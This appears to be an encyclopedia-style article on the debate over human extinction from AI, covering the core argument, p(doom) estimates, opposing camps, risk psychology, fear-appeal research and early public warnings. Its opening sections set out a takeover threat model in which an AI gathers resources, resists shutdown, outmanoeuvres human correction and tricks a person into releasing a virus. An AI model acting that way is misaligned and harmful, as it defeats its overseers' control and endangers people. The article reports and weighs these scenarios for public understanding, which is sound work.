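# Talking about human extinction from AI: public warnings, their reception and the disputes among AI safety researchers

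## The extinction claim, the parties, and what calm discussion would mean

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible outcome of AI development in which AI systems cause the death of every human. Some AI researchers, including people who build the most capable systems, publicly warn of it, and a few think it is the most likely outcome if development continues. Others regard the idea as speculation, or as a distraction from the harm AI does now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about the danger in 2003, but for years mostly specialists discussed it. Open letters brought it into the newspapers in 2023, and it reached a much larger public in September 2026, when a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned over the danger.

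Whether the claim is true and whether people can discuss it calmly are separate but connected questions. If researchers don't say exactly what they think, or listeners refuse to hear it, nobody corrects the mistakes on either side.

### The argument

The argument has many versions. Most of them share these steps:

1. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and they may succeed.
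2. Developers do not write down a modern AI system's goals line by line. They train the system by rewarding some outputs over others, and the result may pursue something its makers never intended. Getting a system to pursue the goals its makers do intend is the problem of alignment.
3. More computing power, more energy and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal. A system that plans well may therefore gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever its final goal is.
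4. A system that plans better than people do can outmanoeuvre their attempts to correct or stop it.
5. If nothing in the system's goals protects human life, people die because the system puts the planet to other uses.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning and finds nearly this sequence in 14 chains from 12 speakers. Its version includes a premise that the short form tends to leave unstated, which is that most possible sets of goals have no place for humans. Someone who thinks training on human writing and human feedback will reliably produce goals with a place for humans can accept much of the rest of the argument and still reject the conclusion.

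Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, told CNN, in a 2026 report republished by Scripps News, that by extinction he means "literally everyone", down to "the last human drawing the last breath". He argues that if AI systems could better achieve their goals with more computers, and had no reason to keep the Earth habitable, they would by default change it into something people could not survive. They would not need to be malicious to do this. In Bostrom's old thought experiment, which makes the same point, a machine told only to produce paper clips turns the Earth into paper clip factories.

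The argument does not require consciousness either, though many people assume it does. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to object that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now describes his old objections as first-layer arguments, which come to mind at once and already have standard rejoinders. The rejoinder in this case is that a system can select actions that advance an objective, as a chess program does, whether or not it feels anything. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but add that although resources and continued operation could help a system advance its objective, it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

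Scholarly versions of the claim often stop short of saying that everyone will die. According to the review of threat models in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Dung argues from four premises that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and Cotra argues that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI, without specific countermeasures, probably leads to a loss of control. Extinction requires further argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. An argument for extinction has to show why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next.

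The two sides disagree sharply over how much of this detail anyone needs to provide. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that making a lethal virus depends on sequence, temperature and ordering, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He considers appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and an inadequate basis for legislation. Soares replies that the particular weapon doesn't matter, because a system far more capable than people would find methods that people cannot foresee. His reply is consistent, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the premise that such a system will exist.

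Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, distinguishes deliberate misuse of powerful AI as a weapon from loss of human control over it. In a misuse case, the system may work as intended for someone who wants to kill. Better alignment would not help, and an AI that faithfully obeys its user could make matters worse. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports that many AI researchers think the main danger is people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. The distinction is less clear in some cases. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines an AI that tricks a human into building and releasing a virus. This is still a case of lost control, even though a human releases the virus.

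### Existential risk and p(doom)

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An extinction risk is narrower, covering only the death of every human. Sienicki and Sienicki name two existential outcomes that leave survivors. One is a collapse from which civilisation can never recover. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in material comfort, but have no meaningful influence over civilisation's course and no realistic way to regain it. The vocabulary is disputed, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note in *Views on AI aren't binary* that critics of the extinction debate also call a risk "existential" when it threatens particular individuals or communities.

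People in the field often state their belief as a number called p(doom), their own probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes clear that there is no standard method for estimating it. Each figure depends on a person's judgement about how fast AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how well governments will respond. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gives 10% to 20%, and Axios quotes him as saying that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

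Besides being guesses, estimates that all mention 10% can differ in the outcome, deadline and conditions they cover. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That is a broader outcome than extinction, and billions of people could survive it. The same paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their estimates assumed that someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task, which may never happen.

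Conditions alone can change a figure a good deal. If only superintelligence could cause extinction from AI, then over any given period

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction | superintelligence),

where the last term is the probability of extinction given that someone builds superintelligence. Suppose two people both think the chance of superintelligence this century is one half. One says "10%" and means the conditional probability, so her overall estimate is 5%. The other says "10%" and means the overall estimate, which implies a conditional probability of 20%. They agree on the number and differ by a factor of two about the danger.

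Figures can also change when people repeat them. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI summed up a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts as a median of "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that in 2023 it randomly assigned respondents one of three wordings of the question, and the medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The questions covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment as severe as extinction. If Scher had that survey in mind, he took the higher median and left out the outcomes that people survive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a much higher figure, 62%, for a much milder outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

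Some who take the risk most seriously would drop the term p(doom). Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that each meaning of the term has its own crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view. One dispute may turn on whether today's language models can lead to general intelligence at all, another on how hard it would be to align a superintelligence. A reader's comment under King's post imagines Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Both expect AI to disempower humanity and neither expects it to kill everyone, but only Alice counts disempowerment as doom. They really disagree because Bob thinks disempowerment is worth accepting, which the two numbers don't show. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has a related complaint, reproduced in the forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, that the useful probability depends on what people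 do about the danger. He would rather ask what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues for keeping the number because most people have never heard the arguments, and asking for a figure leads naturally to asking why. That is a fair reason to use the number as an opening question, but it is close to useless as a summary of anyone's position without the event, the time span and the condition.

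### The parties

The people who argue about extinction from AI fall roughly into four parties.

MIRI is the best-known group among those who expect extinction unless AI development stops. Soares and Yudkowsky argue this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Scher told TVW that superintelligence built with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". People in this party generally want an international halt that binds every relevant company and government. Opponents often call them "doomers", usually as an insult.

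A second party thinks the risk is real but manageable, and works on it from inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Those who favor building it anyway usually argue that others will do so regardless, and that careful developers at the front can study the strongest systems and set standards for the rest. Critics usually reply that each careful developer adds another competitor to the race. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes lab leaders who quote high probabilities while staying "firmly on the path of unabated AI development". That description is now slightly out of date, since several executives endorsed slowing down in September 2026. This party also overlaps with the first. Hubinger remains at Anthropic, while his colleague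 Jacob Coxon, who held similar fears, left.

Present-harm critics want attention on what AI does now, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and violations of labour rights. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their charge that preoccupation with speculative futures diverts research and regulation from these problems. Bristow and colleagues attribute the dispute partly to probability, because the critics think the chance of uncontrollable AI is negligible for the foreseeable future, and partly to values. The critics give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens, while alignment researchers tend to give priority to the greatest number of people, including future generations. Both groups still support many of the same policies, and neither trusts technology companies to regulate themselves.

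The fourth party thinks the scenario is unfounded. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers an unstoppable AI takeover far less likely than a nuclear holocaust and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read and hear. Xing doubts the scenario's physical steps. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne, told Gulf News that the arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". *The Economics of p(doom)* traces much of the division among experts to whether they see AI as a tool that people control or an agent that people cannot control.

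Plenty of people fit none of these descriptions, or more than one. Many present-harm critics share LeCun's worry about concentrated power. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concluded that extreme confidence in either direction is hard to justify.

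### Three tests of calm discussion

People can discuss extinction calmly while still worrying about it. Calm discussion requires speakers to say what they believe, listeners to take it in, and opponents to identify where they disagree, and each requirement can be used to test whether a discussion is calm.

Speakers face pressure both to water down what they believe and to inflate it. One commenter on the forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy in a 2020 survey about giving 65% to outcomes that they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. Another, on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, complained that the careers charity 80,000 Hours had published a risk range of 1% to 10% in 2017, when most specialists in the field privately thought the risk was higher. These are anecdotes from people who take the risk seriously. Guerrero-Saade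 suspects the opposite problem, that frontier labs like doomsday scenarios because they help with recruitment.

Calm discussion requires that audiences can consider the claim without dismissing it out of hand or suffering disabling distress. A listener who hears the argument and then rejects it meets this requirement, but one who avoids hearing it does not. Gowers avoided the subject for years because he feared he might become morally obliged to act. He wondered how he would face his small grandson if he came to believe in a 30% risk and did little about it. He eventually read about the subject and remains undecided.

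An exchange in October 2026 between the blogger Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that opponents may struggle to find what they disagree about and change their minds. Pinker declined a public debate because, he said, such events are confrontational and do not serve the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed, said he had not proposed the debate to seek truth, and called Pinker's writing on the subject dishonourable. The two men did at least go on to answer each other's arguments in writing.

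Several kinds of evidence bear on these tests. Psychological theory suggests why people might avoid or distort the subject, but does not establish how often they do. The record of public warnings shows what speakers said, and only occasionally what they thought in private. Experiments that assign messages at random can isolate a message's effect, though usually they test a single message on strangers and measure the effect soon afterwards. Polls measure how widely people hold a belief, and their results are sensitive to wording. Episodes of distress or violence show what can happen outside a laboratory, where causes are harder to establish. Structured exercises, in which experts with opposed views work through their reasons together, come closest to testing whether opponents can find a crux, though the discussion is far more patient than a public quarrel. Accounts of the AI safety community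 (the researchers, funders, forums and campaign groups concerned with catastrophic risk from AI) reveal pressures on speakers that polls would miss, but many of their writers have a side in the dispute.

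## Why extinction is hard to think and talk about

People's concern about a disaster grows very slowly with the number of victims. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, or scope neglect. In the best-known demonstration, researchers asked three groups of people how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group considered 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

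*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) retells this experiment in a survey of mental errors that could distort thinking about threats to humanity. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and base the amount they offer to pay on how the picture makes them feel. The pattern is similar when the victims are human. In another experiment, researchers raised the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, and people offered only four times as much money to remove the risk.

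Where numbers have any effect at all, concern tends to rise with the logarithm of the death toll. If N is the number of deaths, then roughly

concern = a + b × log₁₀(N),

so every tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount, b. By this formula the step from 80 million deaths to 8 billion adds 2b, and so does the step from 8 deaths to 800. Applying the formula to billions of deaths is an extrapolation, but it suggests why "everyone" may sound only slightly worse than "very many people".

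Yudkowsky suspected that extinction also puts people in a different frame of mind. He had met people who would be horrified by a proposal to destroy Paris, and more horrified to hear that their child had cancer, yet who discussed the end of humanity "with perfect calm". They associated the phrase with novels and prophecy rather than with the deaths of their own families. He offered this only as an anecdote, and noted that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

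Composure can also mislead other people. In the bystander experiments Yudkowsky describes, smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it. In an unclear emergency, people look at others' faces for clues while keeping their own composed, so everyone concludes that nothing is wrong. A researcher who calmly mentions a 10% chance of extinction may therefore convince listeners that he can't mean it.

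### How bad people think extinction would be

About a decade later, Schubert, Caviola and Faber ran the missing experiments for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Nearly everyone ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants which gap was bigger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying.

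The gap between no deaths and 80% of people dying is four times as large as the gap between 80% and 100% if only deaths count. But the second gap can be far larger for someone who counts the future, because survivors could rebuild. Schubert and colleagues say that people who pick the second gap as the larger one find extinction "uniquely bad". They also tried versions in which the victims were zebras, people were sterilised instead of killed, or participants were reminded to consider the long term or told that any surviving humanity would have a very long and happy future.

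| Version of the question | UK public: extinction uniquely bad | US public: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survivors would have a very good future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The figures partly support this, since a short reminder of those consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed after the reminder, so neglect cannot be the whole explanation. Some people may simply care more about people alive now. The version that persuaded the most participants also described a paradise, which few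 people in the AI debate would accept as a forecast.

The same researchers asked the unprompted question to people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause, and 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad. The sample is tiny and came from a newsletter and social media groups, but the difference from the public is very large. When someone from this group warns of extinction, they may be thinking of the loss of all future generations, while most listeners are thinking of a huge number of deaths. They can therefore disagree about how much to give up to avoid the risk, even if they agree on every fact about AI.

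Most people think extinction would be bad, and they don't think it is especially unlikely. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. The median respondent said the chance would have to be 30% in the United States, and 40% in China, before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority.

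People give reducing extinction risk a lower priority when they have to weigh it against other issues. Asked only whether it should be the highest priority, 63% of one American sample agreed. Another American sample, given a list of eight issues, ranked it sixth on average, below healthcare, education and law and order but above transport.

Coleman and colleagues tried twice to change these priorities with argument. They first asked some participants how high the risk of losing a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the participants' threshold for making extinction the top priority from a 20% risk to 9.5%, but they still gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than a control group did. The researchers then taught another group to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. This didn't change priorities either,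 and the trained group gave a lower median estimate of the chance of extinction, 5% compared with 12% among the untrained. Persuading people with arguments about probability may therefore do little to change what they want governments to do.

### Death, rapid growth and unfamiliar dangers

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction face three more obstacles, and they favour messages about jobs and children instead. They work for campaign and policy organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation.

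Trippenbach and colleagues see avoidance of death as the main obstacle. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and minimising or rejecting the reminder. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. That inference is too strong, given that a resignation post about the danger drew more than 110 million views in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Viewing a post doesn't necessarily mean engaging with it, but that many views are hard to reconcile with a general inability to look. People can also avoid the subject for reasons other than fear of death, as Gowers did.

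People also underestimate exponential growth, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that even educated people who know about this bias do so. A capability that doubles every four months will double nine times in three years, reaching 512 times its original size. Someone who saw it go from 1 to 2 in the first four months, and expected it to keep gaining 1 every four months, would predict 10. Scenarios in which AI speeds up AI research depend on this sort of compounding, and they can seem absurd to someone who expects growth in a straight line. But the bias does not show that the growth will continue, and a sceptic may understand doubling and still expect it to stop.

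The remaining obstacle is that nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast this with *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy at a time when many people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. Films about AI have mostly shown killer robots and heroes, which can make a serious warning sound like the plot of a film.

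These explanations are easy to abuse. A believer can tell a sceptic that he is in denial about death, and the sceptic can answer that the believer enjoys stories about the apocalypse. Yudkowsky warned against both moves in 2008, asking "if there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He wrote that anyone who accuses an opponent of a psychological error should first show that the opponent has the facts wrong.

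### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Doctors and advertisers have used fear appeals for decades, and researchers have worried for almost as long that they put people off. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, in 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three reactions to frightening topics. People stopped paying attention, became aggressive towards the person delivering the message, or avoided and played down the threat.

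The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to predict when this will happen. A listener first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores it. If it frightens her, she considers efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether she is able to take it. If she believes both, she tries to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. Otherwise, she tries to control her fear. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of messages about alcohol, calls these responses danger control and fear control.

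Extinction from AI looks like a clear example of a threat that would prompt fear control. The threat is extremely severe, and an ordinary person has no obvious way to protect herself comparable to getting vaccinated. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 92% of one American sample said that humanity could do something to reduce extinction risk. But when another sample rated how much various actors could achieve on a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. Under Witte's model, someone who hears that everyone may die, and believes that only governments can prevent it, will tend to turn away from the warning unless she also believes that she can influence governments.

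The largest test of such predictions is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many earlier studies. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They measured the effect of a fear appeal with

d = (average with the fear appeal − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation,

and found an overall d of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the fear appeal ended up more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. That is a modest effect, but it is in the intended direction.

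The results support only a weak form of Witte's claim about efficacy. Messages worked better when they assured people that they could act or that acting would help, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that messages without such assurances backfired. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones. The results are also evidence against the idea that people cannot bear to hear about death. Of the 248 studies, 89 used messages that mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues drew three predictions about those messages from terror management theory, and none held up.

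Other researchers still dispute the value of fear appeals. A 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found negative effects, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who argue that fear works only in rare cases. Much of the supporting evidence concerns what people say they think or intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

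Applying the meta-analysis to AI raises a larger problem. A fear appeal "works" in this research if it persuades people, and only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear directly, so a message could succeed by that standard and still leave someone sleepless. Many of the messages also dealt with health risks that a person can reduce alone, such as by going to a cancer screening, and messages worked better when they recommended doing something once rather than repeatedly. Campaigning for an international agreement on AI takes years and depends on millions of other people. The meta-analysis is good evidence against the claim that frightening people always drives them away, but much weaker evidence about whether they will then do anything difficult.

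Climate change is a closer comparison, since it also threatens everyone and no individual can stop it. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. An intervention meant to arouse negative emotions about the climate raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention did. But the largest gain in belief was only 2.3%, from making climate change feel closer, and the largest gain in support for climate policies was only 2.6%, from writing a letter to a member of a future generation.

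The researchers also paid for a tree for each page participants completed of a dull task, up to eight pages. The task was to pick out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. No intervention led to more trees than the control, and arousing negative emotions appeared to reduce the number. Boredom may explain some of that reduction, because the interventions that reduced planting were also the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the 11 interventions increased planting, but the one based on negative emotion did not.

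A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found some strategies that did motivate action, so the failure with trees may not hold for every task. It also found that telling individuals their own carbon footprint, a method that major environmental agencies promote, had no effect. The climate results suggest that people may widely share a bleak post about AI without making much further effort. Experiments with messages about extinction from AI are needed to establish whether they have this effect.

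### What a 10% chance means

Even when a speaker and a listener have the same event, time span and condition in mind, a figure such as 10% can mean quite different things to them. Suppose a researcher has two pictures of how AI will develop. In one, developers can correct a system's goals as they go, and the chance of doom is close to zero. In the other, correction fails about half the time and doom follows. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the safe picture is right and a 20% chance that the dangerous one is. Her p(doom) is then

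P(doom) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10.

Her 10% comes mostly from not knowing which picture is right. She thinks AI is probably safe, but she also sees a one in five chance that humanity's odds of survival are 50%.

If an airliner crashes on 10% of its flights, by contrast, the figure is a frequency, and a thousand flights would produce about a hundred crashes. A passenger would infer that engineers had measured the rate, that the aircraft had a known defect, and that anyone selling tickets for it was committing a crime. Axios makes a similar comparison, imagining Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. It explains that people inside a lab may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm.

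The public is right, however, that a risk that comes from ignorance is still a risk. If a new aircraft that nobody has flown has a 20% chance of a design flaw that would bring down half of its flights, its first passengers face a 10% chance of crashing. That is the same chance they would face on the airliner with the known defect, and they have just as good a reason to stay on the ground.

The two aircraft differ in how much we can learn from flying them. If the new aircraft lands safely ten times, the flaw is almost certainly absent, and the chance of a crash on the next flight falls to about 1 in 8,000. Ten safe landings by the airliner with the known defect leave its risk at 10%. The researcher's estimate can move just as far as the new aircraft's. If she saw evidence three times as likely in the dangerous picture as in the safe one, she would raise the probability of the dangerous picture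 from 20% to 43%, and her p(doom) from 10% to 21%. Asking what evidence would change her figure is therefore much more useful than arguing about the figure. But we can't test for extinction repeatedly, as we can test an aircraft, so the evidence has to be indirect.

The researcher also has reason to doubt that the safe picture carries no chance of doom. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people gave ranges for unfamiliar quantities and were 98% confident that each range contained the true value. The true value fell outside the range 42.6% of the time. Experts have done badly on similar tests, and Yudkowsky called his own earlier forecast of a 90% chance of artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025 "complete gibberish". If the safe picture carries even a 5% chance of doom, the researcher's total rises from 10% to 14%. Overconfidence in the dangerous picture could instead make the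 total too high.

### Discourse impairment

Communication about extinction can also fail across a whole society. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) used the term "discourse impairment" for cases where people and institutions fail to assess and deal with existential risks from AI because they have trouble communicating about them. The paper lists this as a separate risk, alongside unsafe development races and the economic displacement of humans, among social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely.

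One cause they describe is alarmism. If people repeatedly raise unreasonable fears about human survival, the public may stop listening. This is hard to avoid even when the warnings are accurate. If each one is about a 10% risk, about nine out of ten will be followed by no disaster, and those will look like false alarms to people who heard the warning but not the number.

Fear of seeming alarmist can lead researchers to understate risks. Critch and Krueger cite an argument that climate scientists may do this systematically in their risk estimates. An AI researcher who softens a warning for the same reason protects her credibility but gives the public a false idea of what she thinks.

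Politicisation is another cause. Views on climate change in the United States have come to follow party lines, and if views on AI did the same, people could infer a speaker's loyalties from her estimate of the risk and stop listening to her reasons. Critch and Krueger add that researchers may stop sharing ideas they consider dangerous to spread, and that the public may associate the subject with science fiction.

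Critch and Krueger foresaw these possibilities in 2020, with some support from other fields, but did not measure how far any of them had progressed. They proposed tracking whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly to each other and to the public, and whether public and expert opinion agree. They had no technical research to suggest for this, but thought social scientists might be able to help.

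## How researchers have warned the public, from 2000 to mid-2026

Critch and Krueger wanted someone to track whether AI researchers feel able to state their views honestly in public. The public warnings are a partial record, showing what speakers chose to say and how journalists first reported it, but not what audiences came to believe. Between 2000 and 2025 the typical warning shrank from a long essay to a single sentence, and campaigners then turned to films and sponsored videos. Shorter warnings were easier to sign and repeat, but they left out most of the reasons AI might kill people.

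### Essays, a debate and a book

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote Wired magazine's April 2000 cover story, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans "an endangered species". Joy recounted that in a hotel bar in 1998, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had said that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy then read a passage in Kurzweil's forthcoming book about people who depend on machines so heavily that they can't switch them off. He found on the next page that the passage had been written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He began showing the passage to friends and watching their reactions when they discovered who wrote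 it.

Joy's argument differs from the one researchers usually make now. He worried mainly that a robot or an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, might reproduce and get out of control. He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

The first replies were calm. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Brown and Duguid compared the essay to predictions from the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. By October a local newspaper article, Dixon's *Manifest Technology* (2000), had the subtitle "Star Trek or Terminator?", a comparison Joy had partly invited by bringing up *Star Trek* himself.

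Yudkowsky wrote for far fewer people. His draft chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006) begins by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is "that people conclude too early that they understand it". The finished chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), takes up 38 pages of an academic volume on global catastrophes. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the aim of his employer, the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The term comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve itself would keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind.

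In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated this idea with Yudkowsky online. Their collected posts, with later additions, run to more than 700 pages. Hanson called one of his closing posts "What Core Argument?", which suggests that the two had still not settled what the argument was, despite having unlimited space.

Other researchers were mostly unimpressed. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) quotes a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control.

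These obscure early writings later became evidence in a different dispute, over whether people who warn of extinction mean it. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that Yudkowsky and others spelled out the same beliefs for two decades, including years when AI of this kind was science fiction. He finds the danger "too silly to credit" but thinks they have earned the right to be treated as sincere. His argument is persuasive about Yudkowsky, who had no AI product to advertise, but less so about company executives who began giving warnings once they had products to sell.

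Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued at length that AI could cause human extinction, and Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking brought that conclusion to a much larger audience. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Neither man was an AI researcher, and most people who heard their warnings did not hear the book's reasons.

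That made the warning easy for specialists to dismiss. The AI researcher David Krueger, who cowrote the paper on discourse impairment, recalls this period in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 article for New Scientist. He writes that he knew the arguments before 2012 but assumed his colleagues had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and they were too quick to call outsiders ignorant for asking.

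Krueger's is one account, from someone who takes the risk seriously, but Yampolskiy's survey also gives many examples of the tone. Sceptics had called the concern "comical", "paranoid" and "Terminator-like fantasies". A paper on deliberately malevolent AI had also led some senior researchers to contact its writers, because they feared what it might do to research funding. Yampolskiy was about as harsh in return, comparing some of his opponents to people who deny climate change.

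### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, tried to unite people worried about AI behind one demand. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause.

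FLI's letter asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. It does not use the word "extinction". Its references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by critics focused on AI's present harms. Someone worried about any of these dangers could find a reason to sign.

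Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) open letter calling for a pause on giant AI, and named Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak first. Two days later, FLI reported over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). It also admitted there that the letter had leaked early and that some people had maliciously added false names. FLI's page for the letter showed 31,810 signatures in August 2026.

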